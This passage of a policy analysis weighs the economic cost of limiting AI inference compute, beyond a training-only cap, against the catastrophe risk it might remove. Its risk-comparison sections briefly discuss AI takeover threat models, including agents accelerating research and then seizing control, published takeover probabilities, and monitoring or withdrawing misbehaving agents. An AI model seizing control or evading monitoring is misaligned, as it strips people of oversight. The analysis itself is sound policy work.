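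Customer checks and provider-run classifiers don't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. One actor in Anthropic's report, which the company links to Chinese military research, was already running a self-hosted model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. Such a group could continue with its own model after Anthropic closed its accounts, though only at that model's level of ability.

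Ord expects open models to become less dangerous if good performance comes to depend on large amounts of inference, because users would have to supply the hardware themselves. That would be an obstacle to misuse on the scale of a major AI company, but most of the misuse described here is far smaller. With enough willing participants, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored could handle nearly 600,000 persuasive conversations a day.

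A serving limit that exempted small clusters could even encourage abusers to buy their own. Such a cluster, at about $500,000, would cost about 70 cents per H100-hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity and staff. If the limit raised the price of commercial inference from $4 to $8, an abuser who could keep the machines busy would have more reason to buy them. The abuser would also escape the provider's monitoring.

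A training-only cap would at least prevent open models from becoming much more capable, but it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. Protection against those models has to come from outside the AI industry. Messaging services can verify their users, which limits how many people a fraudster reaches. Software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them, and laboratory suppliers can check who is buying their materials.

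## Estimating the economic cost beyond that of a training-only cap

A training-only cap already has an economic cost, because people lose what better models would have done for them. The cost of adding a serving limit is only the further loss:

added cost = loss under both limits − loss under the training-only cap alone

In the running example, where the limit cuts serving capacity from 9.5 million to 4 million H100-equivalents, the added cost is the value of the work that the other 5.5 million would have done with models that have stopped improving. An estimate that assumes models keep improving overstates the added cost, because the same chips could do more valuable work with better models.

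### Revenue, share prices and what users lose

Revenue and share prices are easy to observe, but they can be poor guides to what a limit costs society. In the running example with an elasticity of 1, operators earn $333 billion a year with or without the limit, because the price of an H100-hour rises from $4 to $9.50. Users still lose. They pay $5.50 more for every hour they keep buying, and they give up all the uses worth between $4 and $9.50 an hour. On this demand curve, their loss is

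old revenue × ln(new price ÷ old price) = $333 billion × ln(9.50 ÷ 4) ≈ $288 billion a year

If the unused chips already exist, society loses the same $288 billion, less the electricity saved. If nobody builds them, their would-be owners save about $193 billion a year, which reduces the net loss to society to $95 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. Without the limit, the price is $4 and revenue is $333 billion in every row.

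| Elasticity of demand | Price of an H100-hour | Operators' revenue | Users' loss | Society's loss, chips never built | Society's loss, chips idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $22.56 | $791 billion | $915 billion | $265 billion | $458 billion |
| 1 | $9.50 | $333 billion | $288 billion | $95 billion | $288 billion |
| 2 | $6.16 | $216 billion | $117 billion | $41 billion | $234 billion |

When demand is inelastic, the limit more than doubles operators' revenue, while users lose more than in any other row of the table. A cost estimate based on share prices could then have the wrong sign. Share prices reflect expected profits, so shares in companies with large data centres might rise because of a rule that made everyone else poorer.

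The evidence on elasticity is mixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1, close to the middle row. If that estimate includes customers switching between models, the elasticity for all inference is lower, because switching models does not avoid a general limit. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens used through the OpenRouter marketplace, found that demand was inelastic overall, although hobbyists moved quickly to cheaper models. By contrast, *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes that demand is elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

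These findings are compatible if the elasticity grows with time. A firm that has built its customer service around AI can't rebuild it in a month but can over several years. A sudden limit would therefore cost users more per year at first than the same limit announced long in advance. The loss can't yet be measured directly. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), there are no well-developed benchmarks for the productivity that firms lose when AI service gets worse.

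### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, the reviewer of Plan A quoted earlier, built a model of how a pause in AI development would affect share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments and predict how much political opposition a pause would meet. In the model, an international agency sharply restricts AI development in 2028 and 2029. Spending on training falls by 90%, which frees compute and makes inference cheaper, so higher demand for inference offsets part of the loss. AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the normal speed during the pause. Afterwards, regulation holds progress to half the speed it would otherwise have reached.

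McCluskey estimates that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would fall by 27.8% at once and still be down 17.6% a year later. Chip companies would initially lose 56% of their value and leading AI developers 69%. Companies outside AI would lose 12% but recover nearly all of it within a year, because he expects investors to overreact briefly and some who had borrowed to buy shares to sell. He warns that the figures depend on some fairly arbitrary assumptions.

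The model also gives AI revenue for each year to 2040, with and without the pause. The yearly differences add up to $543 trillion, which has a present value of $112 trillion in the model. This implies a discount rate of about 18% a year if the valuation date is 2028, or about 14% if it is 2026. McCluskey expects interest rates in 2029 of about 11% without regulation and 7% with a pause. Investors might well demand a return above the interest rate for revenue this uncertain, but discounting at those interest rates would make the loss much larger. Discounted to 2028, it would be about $195 trillion at 11% and about $277 trillion at 7%.

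Hardly any of the $112 trillion comes from the pause itself. At an 18% discount rate, the losses in 2028 and 2029 make up about 1.5% of the total, while the losses from 2038 to 2040 make up more than half. By 2040, AI revenue without a pause reaches $200 trillion a year, compared with a world economy of a little over $100 trillion today. That projection depends on economic growth rising to 30% a year. McCluskey offers this growth path mainly as what markets would predict in 2028. The present value is therefore mostly an estimate of what slower progress in the 2030s would cost if AI were about to cause explosive growth.

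The model also gives an implied loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies. Share prices couldn't fall by that much, because the model values all the AI companies together at only $37 trillion before the pause. The $840 trillion is 7.5 times the $112 trillion present value of lost revenue, to within rounding, so the program appears to multiply that present value by a ratio of share price to revenue. Investors use such a ratio to estimate a company's value from one year's revenue, and it already allows for revenue in later years. Applying it to a 13-year total therefore counts future revenue twice.

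The immediate fall of $20 trillion comes from a separate calculation, in which each group of companies loses a share of its existing value. AI companies account for about $16 trillion of it, which is roughly consistent with $112 trillion of lost revenue if about 14% of that revenue would have become profit. That margin is believable for an industry that spends so heavily on chips. The $20 trillion is the better guide to investors' losses, but it leaves out what users would have gained beyond the price they paid.

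### How much value depends on new training

In McCluskey's model, the most useful setting for judging a serving limit is "training dependence", the share of AI's near-term value that requires new frontier training runs. At the low setting of 0.25, most of the value comes from deploying and refining existing models, and the S&P 500 falls by 22.2%. It falls by 27.8% at 0.5 and by 31.2% at 0.8. The companies in the model are worth $72 trillion in total, so the difference between the low and high settings is about $6.5 trillion.

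A serving limit puts at risk the value that AI would still provide under a training cap. Suppose AI would produce $1 trillion of value a year without any policy, and a serving limit removes a third of the value that existing models provide.

| Training dependence | Lost to the training-only cap | Added by the serving limit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $250 billion | $250 billion | $500 billion |
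| 0.5 | $500 billion | $167 billion | $667 billion |
| 0.8 | $800 billion | $67 billion | $867 billion |

The costs of the two rules depend in opposite ways on how much of AI's value existing models provide. If they provide most of it, as critics of serving limits believe, a training-only cap is fairly cheap and adding a serving limit may double the cost. If most of the value depends on models not yet trained, a training-only cap is very expensive, but a serving limit adds little. An advocate can't argue that both rules are cheap by assuming that existing models are valuable when estimating the cost of the training cap and unimportant when estimating the cost of the serving limit.

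McCluskey chose the model's values instead of estimating them, so the model can't show which setting is right. It is also poorly suited to estimating how costs grow with time. In the model, a one-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by 27.5% and a four-year pause lowers it by 29.6%, so the shock and the slower progress expected afterwards must account for most of the fall. A serving limit prevents some use of AI every year it lasts, so its cost should depend much more on its length.

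### Adding a serving limit to the model

In McCluskey's model, revenue dips to $0.91 trillion in 2028 and then grows by about a third in 2029, while the pause is still in force, because customers use more AI even though it has barely improved. A serving limit would restrict this growth.

A rough increment comes from treating all the revenue as serving revenue and holding it at its 2028 level. In 2030, revenue after the pause would otherwise be $1.67 trillion, so the limit removes

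$1.67 trillion − $0.91 trillion = $0.76 trillion

The pause alone removes $2.17 trillion that year. Adding the serving limit raises this to $2.93 trillion, so the limit accounts for about a quarter of the total.

| Year | Revenue with no pause | Revenue with the pause | Lost to the pause | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
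| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2032 | $9.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $6.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $25 trillion | $6.5 trillion |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | $175 trillion | $25 trillion |

If the limit lasted until 2040, the present value of the loss at the model's discount rate would be about $23 trillion, a fifth of the loss from the pause. Even a limit that lasted only through 2030 would remove about $1.1 trillion of revenue in 2029 and 2030 combined.

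A real serving limit would cap compute rather than revenue. As demand grew, the price of each H100-hour would rise, so operators could earn well over $0.91 trillion from the same chips. The $0.76 trillion figure therefore probably overstates sellers' losses in 2030. It could be higher or lower than users' losses, which depend on the shape of the demand curve.

### What AI earns now

McCluskey's projection starts from 2026 revenue of $570 billion, which looks high. In a discussion on 12 November 2026, the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. McCluskey may be using a broader definition, perhaps one that counts both the sale of a chip and the computing sold from it. If serving revenue started from Bernstein's figure and grew at the model's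 rates, the increment in 2030 would be about $0.4 trillion.

Anthropic's accounts show how fast such figures go out of date. The company booked $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). In all of 2025 it booked $4.59 billion (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026). Multiplying the third quarter by four gives an annual rate of $68 billion, but revenue over the 12 months to September was only about $35 billion. A cost estimate based on the annual rate will be about twice as large as one based on revenue booked over those 12 months, and either is valid as long as the basis is stated.

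Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, highlights the slowdown. Revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, whereas the half-year figures imply that it had more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Two quarters are too few to tell whether growth slowed because customers needed less or because Anthropic lacked the chips to serve them. A serving limit would cost little in the first case but a great deal in the second.

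Revenue also leaves out what users gain beyond the price. If a firm saves $34 on an insurance claim by buying $2 of inference, only the $2 counts as revenue. A limit could therefore cost users much more than the lost revenue, although they would give up the least valuable uses first.

### Growth forecasts from modest to explosive

The cost of forgone AI depends mainly on how much AI would have added to the economy, and forecasts of that vary widely. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists predictions ranging from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to 30% annual growth by 2035, in the default case of an Epoch AI model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, whose median forecast for US growth was 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. Their 80% range for growth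 in 2050 in the rapid case was 1% to 7%. Anthropic gives 2030 growth rates of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% in three scenarios, compared with 2% without AI.

The last column of the table shows how much larger an economy would be after ten years at each growth rate than after ten years at 2%. It only illustrates the scale, because few of the forecasters expect a constant rate.

| Forecast | Annual growth | Size after ten years, relative to 2% growth |
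|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, added to 2% | 2.07% | 0.7% larger |
| Economists' median | 2.5% | 5% larger |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 16% larger |
| Anthropic, substantial change | 5.4% | 39% larger |
| Anthropic, extreme change | 15.4% | 3.4 times as large |
| Epoch AI's model, default case | 30% | 11 times as large |

Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects AI to affect only 4.6% of tasks profitably within ten years and to save 27% of labour costs on each. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is at the other extreme because it assumes that AI can eventually do every task and that software can replace workers without needing robots. Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions. Under the model's default settings, a fifth of world output immediately goes to AI development, far more than is spent in reality.

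*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House paper by economists who advise the US president, collects estimates of AI's effect on the level of GDP that range from about 1% to more than 45%. It argues that AI investment had already raised GDP enough in early 2025 to make the lowest estimates look wrong. That is a weak objection to Acemoglu, who estimated how much AI would raise productivity, not how much companies would spend on building it.

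Forecasts of explosive growth are mostly irrelevant to the added cost of a serving limit because they depend on models far better than today's, and a training-only cap would already prevent much of that growth. Anthropic's scenarios help to separate the effects of the two policies because they multiply the share of tasks that AI can do, which a training-only cap holds down, by the share of those tasks on which people use it, which a serving limit holds down.

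Suppose existing models can do 20% of the economy's tasks, the figure in Anthropic's modest scenario. Under a training-only cap, people come to use AI for 40% of those tasks, so it affects 8% of all tasks. A serving limit holds use at 20% of those tasks, so AI affects 4% of all tasks. In the modest scenario, AI's effect on 4% of tasks raises GDP by 1.6%. If the gain is proportional to the share of tasks affected, the limit costs about 1.6% of GDP by halving that share, or $480 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

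Existing models may be more capable than that. If they can do 30% of tasks and the limit holds use at 20% instead of 60%, AI affects 6% of tasks instead of 18%. The difference of 12 percentage points equals the share of tasks that AI affects in Anthropic's substantial scenario, where it raises GDP by 8.3%, or about $2.5 trillion a year. The added cost therefore depends more on what the models can do now and how tight the limit is than on whether AI could one day produce 30% growth.

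Many economists are wary of restricting compute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 45.9% of them opposed a tax on compute, compared with 19.9% who opposed a retraining programme. The survey did not ask them to weigh the tax against a catastrophe, so their answers are at most evidence about the tax's expected economic effects.

### Medicine and science

GDP is a particularly bad measure of forgone health. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece skeptical of the promised boom, predicts that longer lives will be among AI's earliest benefits, through better care for chronic diseases such as diabetes and faster drug discovery. It adds that more old people would strain pensions and care systems and could slow economic growth. A serving limit that prevented those benefits might therefore appear to cost little in GDP because people were dying sooner.

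Little published evidence connects these benefits to the amount of deployment compute. A rough calculation suggests that routine care would need only a modest share of the compute the limit allows. If 500 million people with diabetes each used an agent for ten minutes a day, they would need about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the limit of 4 million. Each patient would use about three H100-hours a year, which would cost $12 at $4 an hour and $29 at $9.50. A rich country's health service could easily afford the higher price, but in a poor country patients might not get the service at all because of the extra $17.

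Drug companies could also outbid most other users for inference, since a successful drug is worth far more than the inference used to develop it. Academic researchers with fixed grants would lose more. Anthropic's economists expect laboratory work and other physical tasks to remain a bottleneck in research, which would limit how much a shortage of inference slows it. If major discoveries need better models than those that exist, the training-only cap might be a larger obstacle than the shortage of inference.

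A delay in medicine is permanent for the people who needed the treatment during it:

lives lost to delay = lives the treatment would save each year × years of delay

If a drug would save 100,000 lives a year and a serving limit delayed it three months longer than the training cap alone would, about 25,000 more people would die. How to weigh such deaths against a lower risk of catastrophe is a separate question. Governments could prevent some of these deaths by reserving compute for medical research, which would take little compute from other users if the calculation for diabetes is typical.

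People also use AI at home to understand a diagnosis or to decide whether to see a doctor. Anthropic's scenarios assign no value to household use, which lies largely outside GDP. Free users would probably lose access first under a limit, so estimates based on GDP miss part of the earliest losses.

### Costs that fade and costs that compound

Falling share prices and cancelled construction would hurt most in the first few years. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this damage with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen by 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. This had raised GDP by 0.3%, because about three-quarters of the spending went on imports. The stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, brought the total effect to about 0.6%. If construction fell back and the gains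 in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

McCluskey's 27.8% fall in the S&P 500 is close to a case Furman has considered. According to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, Furman thinks that a 30% fall in share valuations and a complete halt to data centre construction would not by themselves cause a recession. Debt could make the damage worse. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, another economist cited in the same report, estimates that lenders could lose up to $2 trillion if borrowing for data centres grows as he expects and the boom then collapses in about two years.

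NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* mentions estimates much larger than Furman's, in which AI spending accounts for about half of US growth. Furman's is better for this purpose because it subtracts imports and allows for the higher interest rates that the boom has caused. With less AI construction, interest rates would fall and other investment, such as housing, would partly replace it.

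Much of this cost might arrive with the training-only cap, which would disappoint investors by itself. But a serving limit would also restrict sales of AI services, an important support for investment. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a retreat in AI investment to take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services stays firm. Developers would then have a reason to finish the data centres they had started. Under a training-only cap, they could still use the full capacity of those data centres to serve paying customers, but a serving limit would prevent this however much customers wanted to buy.

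Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. This commitment is 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company in that position could adapt to a training-only cap by selling more inference, but a sudden limit on inference could leave it paying for chips it was not allowed to use. Announcing the limit years in advance, or applying it only to new chips, would avoid much of this waste.

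Job losses could outlast the recession that caused them. Furman worries that companies that lay people off because of AI would not rehire them after a downturn. A downturn caused by a serving limit might lead to fewer lasting job losses, since the limit would also make AI more expensive and give firms more reason to rehire.

The economic costs of a limit compound when it slows growth in knowledge and capital. If a five-year limit keeps GDP 1% below its normal path but does not affect research, it costs a $30 trillion economy $300 billion a year, and the loss ends soon after the limit does. If the limit instead slows research enough to reduce growth by 0.2 percentage points a year for five years, GDP is again about 1% lower at the end, but lifting the limit does not restore the missing knowledge, and the economy goes on losing $300 billion or more a year. Over a longer period, the difference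 between 2.5% and 3.5% growth comes to $11 trillion a year by 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

Economists in that survey thought AI could add most to growth through research. Research plays a much smaller role by 2030 in Anthropic's scenarios. Even under extreme change, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, though the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Under the model's assumptions, extra research also raises the eventual level of knowledge but not its permanent growth rate, so researchers could gradually catch up after a temporary limit ended. If that is right, the compounding cost of a serving limit lasting a few years would be modest, and most of the added cost would come from everyday work that people could not use AI to do during the limit.

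## Comparing risk reduction with cost: methods, estimates and a worked calculation

A serving limit has a cost every year, while its main benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe that may never happen. Economists compare the two using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, that value is $10 million. US government agencies use roughly this figure when they set safety rules, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

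### The break-even risk reduction

The smallest fall in the chance of death that justifies a given cost is

break-even risk reduction = added cost per person ÷ value of a statistical life

Suppose a serving limit costs $1,800 per person more than a training-only cap, or about 2% of US output per head. Then the break-even risk reduction is

$1,800 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.00018, or 0.018 percentage points

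The limit is worth its cost if it lowers each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by more than about 1 in 5,600. At that threshold, 340 million Americans would pay $612 billion to prevent about 61,000 expected deaths.

The threshold is low because $10 million is about 118 years of US output per head. If a limit costs 1% of a year's output, it therefore needs to reduce risk by only about 0.0085 percentage points to justify that cost, and the required reduction rises in proportion to the cost. The same ratio applies to a poorer country if its people value their lives in proportion to their incomes.

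The cost and the risk reduction have to cover the same period. A limit that costs $1,800 per person every year for five years costs $9,000 in total, so it has to remove 0.09 percentage points of risk over those five years to justify its cost.

A catastrophe that kills only some people counts in proportion to the share killed. Removing a 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of the population counts as a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk. Gradual disempowerment is harder to include, because people might lose their influence without dying and economists have no standard price for that loss. Someone who thought it as bad as losing a tenth of the value of life would give it a tenth of the weight of extinction.

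Monetary benefits reduce a limit's net cost. Beraja and Zorzi found that the best temporary tax on automation raised welfare by the equivalent of 0.20% of consumption. US consumption was about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a serving limit that raised welfare as much as their tax would offset only about $110 of the $1,800 annual cost.

### Which changes in risk to count

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% with no policy, 4% with a training-only cap, and 3.9% with both the cap and a serving limit. The two rules together lower the risk by 6.1 percentage points, but the serving limit accounts for only 0.1 of those points. That is still more than five times the break-even figure. But if better monitoring and isolation of agents would have lowered the risk from 4% to 3.92% without the serving limit, the limit lowers it by only another 0.02 points, which is barely above break-even.

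A serving limit might reduce risk in several ways, such as by shrinking agent populations, slowing AI research and reducing misuse. An analyst who adds up these reductions could count the same catastrophe twice. For example, if AI agents sped up AI research and the resulting systems then seized control, the analyst might count the takeover under both agent populations and AI research.

Large risks also overlap. If two independent dangers each have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Halving both dangers lowers that chance to 36%, a fall of 28 points rather than the 40 points found by adding the two reductions. Adding causes almost no error when the risks are small. Halving two 1% dangers lowers the total by 0.99 points, compared with 1 point by addition. Near the break-even figure, double counting is therefore a more serious mistake than ignoring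 this overlap.

A limit that only postpones a catastrophe is worth much less than one that prevents it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. If a one-year limit costs $1,800 and delays the danger by a year without reducing it, the limit pays for itself only if the chance of the catastrophe is at least

$1,800 ÷ $250,000 = 0.72%

This is 40 times the 0.018 points that the limit would have to remove if it prevented the catastrophe altogether.

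Delay is worth more if people use the time to make AI safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching a very powerful AI system against the other dangers that accumulate during the wait. Waiting is best as long as safety improves faster than those dangers accumulate. If another year of work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 90.9%, a proportional gain of 1%, waiting is worthwhile if the other dangers have less than a 1% chance of destroying civilisation that year.

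The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that AI might help prevent. As a delay continues, the risk from AI falls and these other risks rise, until further waiting does more harm than good. According to the post, that point would probably come after decades, not centuries. The greater worry in the post is that an agreement might collapse, or that a country might use hidden chips to build a dangerous system while everyone else waited.

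A serving limit could add to the risk if it left chips idle that a developer could switch to AI research when an agreement failed. If the agreement had a 5% chance of failing, and the idle chips then raised the probability of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the limit would add 0.01 percentage points of risk, cancelling more than half of a 0.018-point reduction.

### Jones on growth and extinction

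Jones's 2023 paper asks how long a society should use an AI technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simplest model, each year of use permanently raises consumption and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Society should continue until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth from AI ÷ annual risk of extinction

In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk, so the right-hand side is 10. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. A 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using AI.

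As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. The left-hand side therefore rises until it reaches 10, at which point society should stop. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare has an upper limit.

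| Gamma | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Consumption at the end, relative to the start | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

With a gamma of 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a gamma of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk. Doubling the annual risk to 2% lowers the right-hand side to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start, whatever gamma is. Jones says he made up the risk figures, but the example shows how a small change in an input that nobody can measure reverses the decision.

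He also considers a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and gamma is 2, society should accept a risk of at most 4.9%. Even if AI made consumption infinite at once, the maximum would rise only to 7.1%, because welfare has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the maximum with 10% growth would rise to 29%. Medical progress is a much stronger reason to take risks than wealth, because longer lives do not lose value in the way extra consumption does.

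Jones's rule can also test a serving limit, provided that the growth it prevents is a permanent loss. The previous section described a limit that slows research and reduces growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. The limit is worthwhile if the annual risk it removes is at least

0.2 ÷ 6 = 0.033 percentage points

When the loss from today's level of income is small, the required risk reduction hardly depends on gamma. It depends much more on whether the loss is temporary. A 2% loss of output for one year requires a reduction of about 0.018 points, while a permanent 2% loss requires 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 points, about 18 times as much.

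The model does not allow for making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds safety progress and the option of a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had returned suboptimal solutions, and that the new results favoured a pause in some cases where the old ones had not.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

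Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. He counts only people alive today. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person.

In the main case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP each year. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the average is 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of them, the best amount is zero, mostly because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

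The 15.8% figure seems far too high for the assumptions behind it. It adds up to about $134,000 per person over ten years. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to compare one year of lost consumption with the effect of ten years of spending. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

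Spending would still be worthwhile if the risk were higher. At a 5% risk, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. The apparent error does not affect the estimate that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000, because that estimate does not depend on the model. But a large willingness to pay does not justify a policy, including a serving limit, without an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes.

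### Bostrom on lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying superintelligence would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a safe person chooses to take a risk.

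In his simplest example, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would extend the average only from 40 years to 60, the same formula gives a maximum risk of 33%. Neither average shows how unequal the outcomes are. At a risk of 97%, launching would almost certainly kill everyone at once and offer only a small chance of very long lives, and many people would refuse that gamble.

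Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the best delay in many cases, since it reduces the value of living for centuries. Under many assumptions, he favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

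*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not argue that this is the correct moral view or the one he holds overall. In his preface to the forum version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

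A training-only cap would already cause most of the deaths in Bostrom's argument, because it would prevent anyone from training a superintelligence. A serving limit adds only the deaths that existing models could have prevented with more compute. About 62 million people die each year. If the limit delayed by one year treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths, about 620,000 more people would die. In a world of about 8 billion people, the limit would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by nearly 0.008 percentage points to offset those deaths. That is more than 40% of the break-even figure of 0.018. The required reduction would be smaller if most of the people who died from the delay were old, since a catastrophe would take more years of life from the average victim.

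Bostrom's brief pause before full deployment resembles a temporary serving limit. But it would apply to a new, enormously capable system, so it gives little support for limiting models that people already use.

### What the published probabilities refer to

Advocates of slowing AI have published several estimates of risk, but none isolates the effect of a serving limit.

| Estimate | Outcome | Policy or condition |
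|---|---|---|
| 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | Development at full speed, in an illustration by the AI Futures Project |
| About 40% | Irreversible AI takeover | US regulation based on safety cases, in the same illustration |
| About 15% | Total catastrophe | The whole of Plan A, according to Kokotajlo |
| Around 10% | Human extinction | Future AI advances, in the summary of expert opinion by Scher and colleagues |

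In the AI Futures Project's illustration, independent assessors examine each American AI company and estimate the risk its work creates. The government requires companies to keep the estimate below a threshold, which would average about 1% a month with three leading companies. Companies could meet the threshold by monitoring their agents more closely, choosing designs that are safer but less efficient, or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. The regime lowers the risk by 35 percentage points while keeping the United States ahead of China.

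The AI Futures Project offers these figures only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about how hard AI will be to align. Its separate proposals on compute would require a minimum amount of service to customers, the opposite of a serving limit. The 35-point benefit is almost 2,000 times the break-even figure, but it applies to a different policy and can't be credited to a serving limit.

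The 15% estimate applies if governments carry out the whole of Plan A, of which the compute permits are only one part. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's creators give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The 75% and 15% estimates refer to different outcomes, so subtracting one from the other would not measure the benefit of Plan A, let alone of the permits.

Surveys of experts have a similar problem. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. They were estimating the danger from all AI, most of which presumably comes from systems that nobody has built. A training-only cap is meant to prevent those systems, so a serving limit could have much less risk left to reduce.

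### MIRI's case against trading the risk for benefits

Scher and colleagues, writing for MIRI, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They note that societies take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider the race to superintelligence worse.

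The break-even calculation supports them if the risk is that large. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million per person, nearly 12 years of US output per head. A person who accepts MIRI's estimate of the risk and believes that a halt would work can therefore reach its conclusion about superintelligence by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

But the argument does not exempt every further restriction from a comparison of costs and benefits. Scher and colleagues say they left inference unrestricted to try to balance the two, and they want world leaders to weigh the benefits and risks of pauses of different lengths. Their refusal to accept a 10% risk is a reason to prevent superintelligence, but it does not show that a limit on inference would remove any of the risk left after a halt on training.

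The calculation may understate how much people want to avoid extinction. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the chance of extinction much worse, which would justify greater caution. If everyone died, nobody would be left to rebuild, and no future generations would be born.

### The critics' numbers

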